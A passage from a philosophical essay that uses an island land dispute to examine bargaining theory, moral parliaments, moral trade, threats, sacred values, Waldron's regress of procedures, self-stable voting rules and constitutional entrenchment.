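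If the rules instead keep 40 plots wild when talks fail, while the quarry still takes the other 60, the disagreement point becomes (40, 0). The communities then maximise (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 70. The farmers get 20 fewer plots than before solely because the rule changed, since both the foresters' desire for trees and the farmers' desire for grain are the same.

In general, if the foresters get *a* and the farmers get *b* when talks fail, the result is *x* = (100 + *a* − *b*)/2.

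| What happens if talks fail | Disagreement point | Wild plots in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The quarry takes everything | (0, 0) | 50 |
| 40 plots stay wild and the quarry takes 60 | (40, 0) | 70 |
| The farmers get 40 plots and the quarry takes 60 | (0, 40) | 30 |
| 40 plots stay wild and the farmers get 60 | (40, 60) | 40 |
| All the land stays wild | (100, 0) | 100 |

In the last two cases the communities have nothing to bargain over, because any change that helps one hurts the other. In the second and third, they reach an agreement, so the guarantee that shaped it never takes effect. Someone looking only at the 70 wild plots might conclude that the foresters were better negotiators.

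A theorist who says "let them bargain freely" has therefore left out one of the most important rules, the one that sets what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) faced the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* when they applied Nash's solution to conflicts between moral theories. They considered several disagreement points, including the worst result for each side, a lottery over which side decides, and doing nothing. On the island, these could lead to very different divisions.

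Nash's solution also does not directly account for need. Suppose the farmers badly need their first few plots and care less about each further one, so that *n* plots are worth √*n* to them, while the foresters value all plots equally. If the quarry takes everything when talks fail, the communities maximise *x*√(100 − *x*), where *x* is the number of plots left wild, which gives about 67. The farmers get only a third of the land because they are more afraid of ending up with nothing. Islanders who want a welfare floor should therefore build it into the disagreement point, so that nobody has to bargain for food.

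Bargaining works best when a few parties value several things differently. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap their belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, and the product of these two gains is larger than any other swap would give. The foresters who own the best soil and the farmers who own the oldest trees could gain from a swap in the same way.

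### Voting and the moral parliament

The more parties a deal needs, the easier it is for one of them to block it. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that when bargaining fails or is impractical, people may vote instead, which imposes decisions on those who do not want them. If 70 islanders are farmers and 30 are foresters, the farmers can win all 100 plots by majority vote and have no reason to offer the foresters any. Requiring a larger majority would protect the foresters, but it would also favour whatever happens when no plan gets enough votes.

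Philosophers have designed a procedure that gives minorities more influence, although it is meant for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction. The utilitarian delegates would give way on most issues to win the one they care about most.

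Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and recommend proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and she likes the pie best and the curry least. She gives 40 per cent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to the view that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 per cent to the view that all animals count, and 20 per cent to a view that forbids eating pork. She would eat the pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

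Bargaining before the vote is essential to this procedure and distinguishes it from simply drawing a ballot from a box. Suppose *n* plots are worth √*n* to each community, and the islanders will draw one of their 100 ballots to decide who gets all the land. The foresters' expected value from the draw is 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same as the value of 9 plots for certain. The farmers' is 7, the same as the value of 49 plots for certain. Both communities would therefore prefer any division with between 10 and 50 wild plots to the draw. Nash's solution would leave 28 plots wild. The farmers now have a good reason to make an offer, which they did not have under majority rule.

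The imaginary delegates in Bostrom's parliament seek compromises because they believe a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the risk of a random draw. Real voters would notice the deception, so the islanders would have to hold a real lottery if the talks failed and accept that an option with a single vote might win.

A parliament also has to decide how many issues to settle together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. By utilitarian standards, it is slightly better to kill the one but much better to fund extinction prevention. By common-sense standards, it is slightly better to help the homeless but much worse to kill. If the two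 theories bargain over each choice separately, Nash's solution has her toss a coin both times, so she might kill someone and also fail to fund extinction prevention. If they bargain over both choices at once, she lets the two die and funds extinction prevention, which does almost as well as possible by the standards of both theories.

On the island, the farmers might likewise give up some plots if the foresters supported a new harbour. Larger packages allow more deals of this kind but are harder to work out. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that considered all of a person's choices at once would offer little practical guidance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse way to handle moral uncertainty than at least one method of averaging the theories' verdicts, partly because bargaining's results depend on how people group their decisions. This objection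 seems less serious for the islanders, who need a settlement that both communities can accept and have no agreed scale on which to average.

### Consensus and compromise

People can also change one another's minds. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas distinguishes consensus, where the parties agree for the same reasons, from compromise, where each party agrees for its own reasons. If the islanders all come to believe that ploughing the steepest plots would ruin the stream they drink from, they can reach a consensus to leave those plots alone. If they then split the remaining plots evenly, the split is a compromise, because the foresters accept it to get land for trees and the farmers to get land for fields, though each community would have taken more if it could.

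Habermas thinks people should turn to bargaining when argument has revealed neither an interest they all share nor a value that clearly comes first. He considers a compromise fair if it is better for everyone than having no arrangement, and if no one free rides or puts in more than they get out. The parties also need equal opportunities to press their interests. He thinks the parties should settle by argument whether the terms of bargaining meet this standard, so he wants a consensus on the rules even when people only compromise on the results.

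Compromise over goods fits a two-tier structure well, but people can disagree about which disputes are open to it. Farmers who want to clear an old forest may see it as something their neighbours happen to enjoy, and offer to clear only half of it. A forester who believes that felling a thousand-year-old tree wrongs the tree will think this offer misses the point, just as freeing half the slaves would be the wrong way to settle a dispute about slavery. If the farmers treat the forest as one interest among others, they have already rejected her view, though they may be right to do so once they have heard her reasons.

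Argument is most useful when a dispute depends on facts, or on reasons that either side might come to accept. But it takes time and may change nobody's mind, so the islanders also need a way to decide if argument fails. This fallback affects how well they argue, because a community that expects to win the vote anyway has little reason to listen.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Communities that cannot agree on how to live together may do better apart. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubted that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso. He proposed a framework in which people may form any community they like, provided that nobody has to join and everyone may leave. A community may abolish private property or require daily prayer, but the central authority that protects the framework may not impose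 either on everyone. Nozick thought people were too complex for anyone to design their ideal society in advance, so they would have to try out communities and abandon the ones that failed.

The freedom to leave also gives members some bargaining power, because a community that treats useful people badly will lose them to another. It does much less for someone old or sick whom no other community wants.

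Children are a harder case, since they did not choose the community they live in. Nozick recognised that they need to know what other ways of life exist, and that their parents may think it important to keep this from them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, whose futures were at stake. On the island, a rule that every child must learn to read and spend time in the other community would help children use their right to leave, though a strict community would find it harder to survive. If the right to leave is what justifies a community's power over its members, the rule seems worth having despite this effect.

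Adults may know about the alternatives and still be unable to afford them. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give several former members of a Hutterite colony a share of its property. Their religion required them to own everything in common, and the colony had expelled them after they joined another church. A farmer who gets nothing after 30 years of work may be free to leave but have nothing to live on, while giving each leaver an equal share could force the colony to sell its land after a few departures. A modest payment, enough to start again elsewhere, would protect leavers without giving them the power to break up the farm.

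Communities also affect one another, as Nozick acknowledged. The foresters' deer eat the farmers' crops, and the farmers' ditches drain the forest. Someone has to settle these disputes, so even communities that live apart need common rules.

Ideas cross borders as well. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) considers how Nozick's framework might work in a world with advanced AI, where propaganda could be much more persuasive and governments could screen everything that crosses a border. One culture may overrun all the others if borders are very open, but if they are closed, communities may trap their members and never learn from outsiders. Ramsahoye wants borders open enough for people to move and for morality to progress, but closed enough to stop a hostile takeover. This would be difficult to turn into a rule, because when people freely convert to a new way of life, those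 they leave behind may see them as victims of such a takeover.

### Moral trade

People who care about what happens everywhere will not be satisfied with a territory of their own, but they may still be able to trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on the long-term future, discusses moral trade, in which people make exchanges for moral reasons. In one example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

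Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between two moral theories. One holds that it is good to create happy people, and the other that it is wrong to create anyone. If she split her money equally between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects would cancel out, and the result would be worth 0 on each theory. If she gave everything to a charity that distributes malaria nets, the result would be worth 3 on each. Giving everything to the charity that one theory favors would be worth 10 on that theory, but the malaria charity is the best bargain available between the two. Two people with these views could make the same deal.

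Forethought sees enormous potential for such trades. People with ordinary ideas of a good life might be content with our galaxy, for example, and leave the rest to utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. People can also share what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods. If some value only bliss and others mainly wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

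Trade helps less when people want similar things. Two worshippers of rival gods agree that worship matters most, but no act of worship honours both gods, so each may gain more by trading with an environmentalist. Trade also requires each side to have something the other wants. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a utilitarian pleading with someone of ordinary moral views to give to charity. The other person thinks giving is optional and wants nothing in return, so the two have no deal to make.

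### Threats

Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. If Annie pays Bob to stop littering, Bob has a reason to litter more next year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a worse case, in which Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may reasonably wish he had never met her.

Nash's original model excluded threats by assuming that neither party could affect the other without consent, but he extended it to cover them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). A threat changes the disagreement point. Suppose that if talks fail, each community gets 40 plots and the quarry takes 20. By the formula above, they will agree on 50 wild plots. Now suppose the foresters can commit themselves to breaking a dam if talks fail, which would destroy 30 of the farmers' plots and 10 of their own. The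 disagreement point falls from (40, 40) to (30, 10), and the two communities agree on 60 wild plots, so the foresters gain 10 plots without breaking the dam.

The rules in the upper tier therefore need to cover threats as well as violence. A game form can exclude breaking the dam from the permitted strategies, but the islanders must also be able to punish anyone who does it, or the threat will still work. The rules must also distinguish a threat from a refusal to deal. A forester who says "I won't sell you timber unless you give me that plot" leaves the farmer no worse off than if they had never spoken, but one who threatens to break the dam leaves the farmer worse off. The distinction depends on what each person was already entitled to. If the farmer has a right to some of the timber, refusing to hand it over is also a threat.

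Forethought is pessimistic about this problem. If suffering counts for more than happiness, even a few threats that people carry out could cancel much of the good that trade brings. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who are. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats and also be stable and acceptable to everyone. That is a reason to agree on a rule before anyone knows who will have the dam.

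### Unequal power

Power can distort a bargain even if nobody makes threats. Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled, but economists also use a version of his solution that gives each party a weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use it to give more influence to moral theories that a person finds more probable. If the foresters have weight *p*, the farmers have weight 1 − *p*, and both get nothing if talks fail, they maximise *x*ᵖ(100 − *x*)¹⁻ᵖ, which gives *x* = 100*p*. If the weights are proportional to their numbers, 30 foresters get 30 wild plots.

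The same formula would give the foresters 30 plots if the weights measured how many lawyers or guns each community had. The islanders cannot determine which weights are fair from the mathematics alone. A rule that counts people seems much easier to justify to both sides than one that counts guns, because it gives each islander's interests the same weight. The rules could also provide both communities with advisers and enough time, so that a skilled negotiator gains less from an opponent's inexperience.

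Negotiation can leave out people it affects. The two communities might agree to dump their waste on the next island, for example, without consulting the people who live there. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a similar worry on a larger scale. If only a few people hold power, there may be no one among them with the right moral views, and trade among them will do nothing for values that none of them holds. Majority rule has a related danger, since a majority may ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. If the farmers dislike the sound of the foresters' midnight singing, they can vote to ban it without learning how much the foresters value it.

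### Goods that people refuse to trade

Some people will not trade certain goods for anything. Suppose a grove is sacred to Edda. She would like a new plough, but she would not accept any risk of losing the grove to get one, however small. Nash's theory assumes that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. If A is the grove and a plough, B is the grove alone, and C is no grove, Edda rejects every gamble that includes C, so she has no utility function of the kind that Nash's solution requires.

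Offering Edda more money for the grove may make things worse. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested the effect of similar offers in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007) by asking Israeli settlers and Palestinians to judge hypothetical peace deals. Among those who regarded the issue as sacred, adding money or other material benefits to a deal increased anger and support for violence. They were less opposed if the other side also made a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own. So the farmers might get further with Edda by acknowledging what the grove means to her than by offering to pay for it.

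The islanders could instead exempt sacred places before bargaining begins, but this would give everyone a reason to claim that more places are sacred. If the foresters declared 40 plots sacred and the rules protected those plots when talks failed, they could expect to end up with 70 wild plots, just as they did with the guarantee. A limit would help. For instance, each community might exempt five plots without explaining why. That would save Edda's grove, but it would not satisfy her if she believes that all the land is sacred. The others can hear her case, and some may change their minds. If most do not, they will have to farm some of the land over her objection.

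## Choosing the rules when the rules are disputed

Edda may object to the vote as well as the farming. She could say that the islanders had no right to settle the matter by voting, and that the elders, who know the history of the land, should have decided. Another vote will not resolve this objection, because she denies that voting is the right way to settle such questions.

### Waldron's regress

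In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people disagree about justice, rights and procedures as deeply as they do about the good life. Rawls had explained why careful and reasonable people may never agree about the good, and Waldron applied the same explanation to disagreement about what people owe one another. People disagree about central cases as well as marginal ones. Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) gives the example of two people who both take free speech seriously but disagree about restricting racist speech, a question close to the centre of that right. This is a problem for two-tier theories, whose proponents hope for more agreement about the rules than about the goods.

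Waldron thinks such disagreement is why people need procedures. The islanders want a common policy on the land even though they disagree about what it should be. A rule that the assembly's decision stands unless it violates somebody's rights will not give them one, since they also disagree about which decisions violate rights. They need a procedure that settles the dispute without starting it again. Waldron favours majority decision because it gives each person's view equal weight and in that sense respects each person.

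But the islanders may disagree about this too. Suppose 60 of the 100 want to decide land questions by simple majority, and 40 want to require two thirds. If they vote on it, the 60 win only if adopting a rule takes a simple majority rather than two thirds. So the islanders first need a rule for choosing the rule, and they may disagree about that as well.

Christiano (2000), in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, turns this against Waldron. If people reasonably disagree about everything, they reasonably disagree about Waldron's own account of legitimacy. If some of their disagreement is unreasonable, Waldron has not refuted philosophers who say that some disagreements over justice are unreasonable. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Christiano adds that if every dispute must go to a higher procedure, "we will be unable to stop the regress of procedures". A farmer might conclude that if the islanders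 have to take a stand on something disputed anyway, they may as well take a stand on the land.

Waldron replies that Christiano has not shown the regress to be vicious. People have to design some procedure, and some reasons, such as whether everyone has a voice, bear on that task but not on the land itself. A passenger on a bus may judge better than a parent whether a child deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to the parent. Moving up a level may also bring in new arguments. In *Disagreement and Response*, Waldron (2006) notes that many people think the considerations relevant to making a constitution differ from those relevant to choosing procedures for ordinary policy.

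These replies answer the farmer better than Christiano. They give her a reason to discuss procedure before she ploughs, but they do not show that the discussion will end in agreement. Waldron also accepts that some people will not want a common decision on every subject. The abolitionist John Brown may have been willing to cooperate with his fellow citizens on many things, but not on slavery. Edda may feel the same about sacred land.

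### Where the regress might stop

Waldron sometimes suggests that people should stop at majority decision because any further requirement is more controversial. He argues that anyone who demands respectful results as well as equal votes favours one disputed view of respect over the others. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, answers that unrestricted majority rule is itself a disputed view of respect, and one that almost everybody rejects. According to Eisgruber, Waldron later concedes that majority rule is not neutral between theories of democracy, and concludes that people choosing a procedure are in a "legitimacy-free zone", where they can only consider what they can get away with. Eisgruber thinks this gives up too soon, because people who cannot find a neutral procedure can still argue about which one is best.

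Brennan and Buchanan expect people to disagree less about more abstract rules. In *Rules and Justice*, they hold that a rule is just if people made it under accepted rules for making rules, which are just if they arose under still more abstract rules, and so on. Suppose a tennis player is about to serve at 4–5 in the final set when the umpire raises the net by a foot. If the tennis federation ordered the change by its accepted procedure, they think it did the player no injustice, since players tacitly accept the federation's procedures along with the rules of tennis. They argue that people behind a thick enough veil of uncertainty have no separate interests to fight over. But farmers who know they will stay in the majority are not behind such a veil.

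Another proposal is to disregard some of the disagreement. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, finds three claims in Waldron that cannot all be true:

1. Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody can reasonably reject.
2. People can reasonably reject any view about justice, fairness or legitimacy.
3. Fair majority decisions have authority over everyone.

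The first two claims imply that no political power is legitimate, which contradicts the third. Estlund would give up the second. He thinks some objections to a basic principle of legitimacy must count as unreasonable even though the people who make them are neither crazy nor vicious. Waldron suggested instead that the first claim should apply only to the duty to obey. A state could then enforce a majority decision against people who reasonably reject majority rule. Estlund replies that if enforcement does not need everyone's reasonable acceptance, the state could have enforced the best laws without a vote.

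*Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State* (Christiano 2015) also stops at a moral principle. It bases the case for democracy on public equality, roughly the idea that people should be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. Hart's regress of lawmakers, by contrast, ended in custom. The islanders already have some way of holding meetings, and they can use it to discuss a better one. That explains how a community gets started, but it gives Edda no reason to think the custom is fair.

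Combining custom with moral argument seems best. The islanders can begin with the procedure they have and argue about changing it, assuming that everyone has equal standing. Someone can always ask for a further justification, but that is true of any claim, including claims about forests. The regress is not a special problem for procedures, because people can justify a procedure with moral reasons as well as with other procedures.

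### Buchanan and Tullock's model

Buchanan and Tullock raised the regress problem themselves in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), asking, "How is the rule itself chosen?" The economists Barbera and Jackson quote this question in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000) but say that Buchanan and Tullock avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people behind the veil of uncertainty might all agree to a rule that requires less than unanimity for later decisions.

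To find that rule, each person compares the possible rules by adding up two kinds of loss, and picks the one with the lowest total. The first loss comes from decisions that other people make against her wishes. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because she can then veto whatever would hurt her. The second comes from the process of reaching a decision. It rises as more people must agree, because they need longer to talk and each can hold out for a better deal.

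Suppose a group has ten members and *k* of them must agree. Let the imposed cost be 100(1 − *k*/10)² and the decision cost be *k*². These formulas are only illustrations. The total is

100(1 − *k*/10)² + *k*² = 2(*k* − 5)² + 50,

which is lowest when *k* is 5. If the group is deciding something graver, so that a bad decision can do four times as much harm, 400 replaces 100. The total becomes 5(*k* − 8)² + 80, which is lowest when *k* is 8.

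| Members who must agree | Decision cost | Imposed cost, ordinary matter | Total | Imposed cost, grave matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 82 | 324 | 325 |
| 3 | 9 | 49 | 58 | 196 | 205 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | **50** | 100 | 125 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 68 | 16 | **80** |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

On these figures, the islanders should let a few people decide when to mend the fences but require broad agreement before anyone fells an ancient forest. They should rarely require unanimity, because with the same decision costs, a tenth person's agreement would be worth getting only if the 100 in the first formula were raised above 1,900.

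Simple majority has no special place in the model, since the best *k* can fall anywhere. But the formulas leave out a drawback of requiring only five votes out of ten. Barbera and Jackson point out that if half the voters favour a change and half oppose it, the first half can adopt it, the second half can reverse it, and so on without end. Requiring six avoids this and raises the total only from 50 to 52.

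The model also assumes that everyone faces the same costs. Suppose a farmer who expects to win most votes replaces the 100 with 25, and a forester who expects to lose replaces it with 400. The farmer's best rule then requires two people to agree, and the forester's requires eight. They need another rule to choose between these rules, which restarts the regress.

Unanimity prevents people from imposing harm on others only if the absence of a decision never harms anyone. In the train compartment, if smoking is allowed until everyone agrees to ban it, one smoker can keep filling the air with smoke by withholding agreement. If the island needs unanimous consent to share grain after the blight, a single farmer can keep the foresters hungry. The model includes the harm of a bad decision but has no separate term for the harm of being unable to make a good one.

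The model also doesn't determine who the ten people are. People on the next island and people not yet born bear some of the costs but don't get a vote. To add the costs together, each person must measure an afternoon of meetings and the loss of a forest on a single scale. That is easier than finding one scale for the whole island, but Edda couldn't do it, because she would accept no risk to the grove for any gain.

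### Voting rules that lose their own vote

If people cannot agree on a rule for choosing rules, perhaps they can look for a rule that would survive a vote held under itself. Barbera and Jackson call such a rule self-stable. In their model, a rule is a number *s*, and a proposal for change passes if at least *s* people vote for it. The rule is self-stable if there is no alternative rule that at least *s* people prefer to it.

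The voters do not yet know which proposals will come up. Each voter has some probability of favouring change on a future issue, independent of the others, and wants the rule that gives her the best chance of getting the result she will want. For each possible number of supporters, she asks whether she would probably be one of them. If so, she wants that number to be enough to pass the proposal.

When the number of voters is odd and everyone has the same probability of favouring change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, even if that probability is very low. If three out of five people support a change, any one of the five is more likely to be among the three than among the two, so each prefers that three votes be enough.

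When people differ, there may be no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters.

| | Chance of favouring a change | Preferred number of votes for change |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-minded members | 1/2 each | 2 |
| One cautious member | 3/8 | 3 |
| One very cautious member | 3/16 | 4 |

The open-minded members want two votes to be enough because, when exactly two members support a change, each of the three has about a 50.3 per cent chance of being one of them. Every possible rule then loses to another:

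- If one vote is enough for change, everyone prefers to require two.
- If the rule is two votes, the two cautious members prefer three, and their two votes are enough to get it.
- If it is three, the three open-minded members prefer two, and they have the three votes they need.
- If it is four, everyone except the very cautious member prefers three, which makes four votes.
- If it is five, everyone prefers four.

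The council could therefore switch between two votes and three forever, partly because changes can pass with less than a majority. Barbera and Jackson show that if a society excludes rules that allow this in advance, at least one of the remaining rules is always self-stable. Here the self-stable rule would be three votes, since the open-minded members could no longer propose two.

The other remedy is to use one rule for ordinary issues and another for changing that rule. Simple majority for ordinary issues, with unanimity for amendments, is self-stable in every society that fits the model. The proof is that simple majority always gives the larger group what it wants, so no other rule does better when everyone's chances of success are added up. If some people would gain from a different rule, somebody else would lose, and that person can veto it. On the council, the open-minded members would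 like to lower the requirement from three votes to two, but the cautious members refuse.

Weaker amendment rules can also work. If the council needs two votes for ordinary changes and three for amendments, the two cautious members cannot raise the ordinary requirement. But requiring a simple majority for ordinary changes and two thirds for amendments may fail. In a society of 16 where 11 people nearly always want change and five almost never do, the 11 would prefer to require less than a majority, and they have enough votes to amend the rule. An amendment rule that is easier to satisfy than the ordinary rule gives little protection. In California in 2000, for example, 53.4 per cent of voters lowered the two-thirds requirement for school bonds to 55 per cent.

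The pair of rules does not resolve Waldron's regress. Barbera and Jackson mention that a third rule could govern changes to the amendment rule, and a fourth could govern changes to the third, but in effect they let the amendment rule serve at every higher level. Someone who thinks unanimity is unfair can still ask who chose it. Their theorem shows that a society could keep such an arrangement once it had one, but not that it should adopt one.

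The higher rule may also fail in practice. Gafni (2025) argues in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* that people who win ordinary votes control budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and may use them to make the amendment rule ineffective even while it formally remains in force.

### When votes can be taken away

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that give everyone an equal vote. Gafni allows voters to propose rules that give people unequal votes, and the results are much worse for democracy.

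Suppose five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. Each gets the result she wants if at least two of the other four agree with her, and the probability of this is 11/16, or about 69 per cent. If three of them excluded the other two and decided by majority among themselves, each of the three would succeed 75 per cent of the time. So the three have a reason to exclude the others, and majority rule gives them the votes to do it. Two of the three could then exclude the third and require both of their votes for any change. Neither would lose by this, because each would still succeed 75 per cent of the time.

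A dictator always gets the result she wants, so she never has a reason to vote for another rule. Gafni proves that when everyone is equally likely to be for or against each proposal, and people who are indifferent may vote either way, only a dictatorship is certain to survive. The proof covers rules under which unanimous votes are decisive and extra support never hurts a proposal. It also assumes that voters don't look ahead. If they did, the three might keep the five-member majority because each feared being the next to lose her vote. Gafni examines this possibility separately.

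### Rules that always choose themselves

The economist Semih Koray set a stricter test in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000). Barbera and Jackson's voters do not know what they will want, and a rule passes if no rival defeats it. Koray's voters know the options and which one each rule would select, and they rank the rules by those results. To pass, a rule must choose itself over its rivals when the voters use it to pick a rule. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it chooses itself whatever people's preferences are and whichever finite set of rivals it faces.

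Koray proves that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A rule is unanimous if it selects any option that everyone ranks first, and neutral if it treats all options alike, whatever their names.

Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, show how an attractive rule can fail. Under the Borda count with five options, each voter gives four points to her first choice, three to her second, and so on down to zero. Suppose three islanders rank five plans for the land, A to E:

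| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islander 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Islander 2 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Islander 3 | E | B | C | D | A |

Plan B gets nine points and plan A gets eight, so the Borda count selects B. If islander 1 were dictator, she would select A. The three islanders then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and her dictatorship. Islanders 1 and 2 prefer A to B, so they rank the dictatorship first. Islander 3 prefers B and ranks the Borda count first. The Borda count therefore selects the dictatorship over itself, by two points to one.

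A dictatorship passes the test easily, because no other rule can give the dictator a result she likes better than her first choice. But passing doesn't show that a rule is good. Koray and Slinko note that an "anti-dictatorial" rule, which always selects whatever one particular person likes least, is also universally self-selective. That person ranks the rule last or tied for last, so it selects itself. Koray's theorem excludes it only because it isn't unanimous.

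Koray and Slinko think the test is too strong, since it compares a rule with absurd rivals that no society would consider. They let a constitution restrict the rivals, for example to rules that never select a plan when everyone prefers another. Some non-dictatorial rules then pass. The Borda count still fails in the example above, because islander 1 likes no plan better than A, so her dictatorship is an allowed rival.

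### Moral principles that nobody votes on

All these theorems are about rules that people keep or replace by voting. But morality, as Hart observed, has no legislature, and "hear the other side" is binding however people vote on it. If most islanders voted never to listen to the foresters again, the foresters would still have a claim to be heard. So the five-member council's trouble does not show that there are no correct principles of procedure, and Koray's theorem does not show that dictatorship is the only consistent one.

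The theorems do count against justifying an upper tier by looking for principles that support themselves, since an unjust principle can pass that test and a good one can fail it. Maud's relatives could all vote for "Only the founding families may decide." "Hear the other side" requires people to hear the case against holding hearings, which might persuade them to abandon the principle.

Gafni's result is a further reason to argue directly for the islanders' equal standing instead of deriving it from majority rule. If their equal standing depended only on a majority vote, three people out of five could gain by taking it from the other two.

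Finally, the theorems assume that people judge rules only by whether the rules will give them the results they want. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy, who supposes that people care about the rules themselves, so someone might object to a dictatorship that would benefit her. This matters for moral principles because a person who accepts one has a reason to keep to it even when another would serve her better. In the example with five plans, if islander 2 objects to dictatorship more than she minds getting plan B instead of A, she votes with islander 3, and the Borda count chooses itself.

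## How open to revision the list should be

The islanders can vote to change the list of principles they write down and enforce, but no vote can remove the foresters' claim to a hearing. They may have written the list badly. Suppose it begins "Hear both communities before deciding about the land", and ten years later a third group settles on the north shore. Read literally, the principle doesn't entitle the newcomers to a hearing. Somebody will want to change the wording, and somebody else may use the revision to weaken the hearing requirement.

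Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. The islanders could forbid all changes to their list, require more than an ordinary vote to change it, or let any majority revise it.

### Three degrees of entrenchment

The main reason for making a principle unamendable is that people may want to drop it just when they most need it. Requiring a large majority to change it does little against people who can frighten or exclude enough of the voters. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. The measure needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and storm troopers in the chamber.

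A list that can't be revised can also preserve its founders' mistakes. The United States Constitution ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress went further and approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The Civil War intervened, and only a few states ratified it. If it had become law and Americans had respected it, they could not have abolished slavery by constitutional amendment four years later.

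One compromise is to make a rule harder, but not impossible, to change. In Denmark, parliament must pass an amendment and then pass it again after an election. Voters must then approve it in a referendum, by a majority that includes at least 40 per cent of the electorate. The delay gives people time to calm down and lets voters remove the politicians who want the change. But strict requirements for amendment protect bad rules as well as good ones. If the islanders need a two-thirds vote to amend their list, 34 of the 100 can block an amendment that would give the newcomers a hearing.

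Most of New Zealand's constitution consists of ordinary statutes, which a bare majority in Parliament can change. Mistakes are therefore quick to correct, and people alive now have the same authority as those who wrote the rules. Easy revision may also help losers accept defeat. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for a future with advanced AI, argues that losers accept elections because every policy is provisional and they expect other chances to win. But a majority can also change the rules that would give them those chances.

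People who win a single vote about a good should not be able to put that good in the upper tier and so exempt it from all later votes. In November 2022 New Zealand's Parliament voted to require the support of 60 per cent of its members for any law privatising water services. Legal scholars objected that this entrenched a policy, whereas Parliament had previously entrenched only a few rules about elections, and the government dropped the clause within weeks. The farmers could make the same objection if the foresters won one vote and used it to entrench "keep 62 plots wild".

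### An amendment clause that amends itself

A list open to amendment usually includes a rule for amending it, and people may want to amend that rule too. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought this was logically impossible. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), he discussed Article 88, which contains the Danish procedure. Suppose the Danes use Article 88 to replace it with a clause that lets parliament amend the constitution alone. Their reasoning would have to go roughly like this:

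1. People may amend the constitution by the procedure in Article 88, and in no other way.
2. By that procedure, they have adopted a clause under which parliament alone may amend the constitution, and nobody may amend it in any other way.
3. Therefore parliament alone may amend the constitution, and nobody may amend it in any other way.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, and Ross held that no valid argument from consistent premises can do that. Yet nobody doubts that the Danes could change Article 88. He concluded that they must be relying on a further norm outside the constitution, which requires them to obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until it names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Nobody can amend this norm. If Ross was right, every legal system has at least one unamendable rule, written or not.

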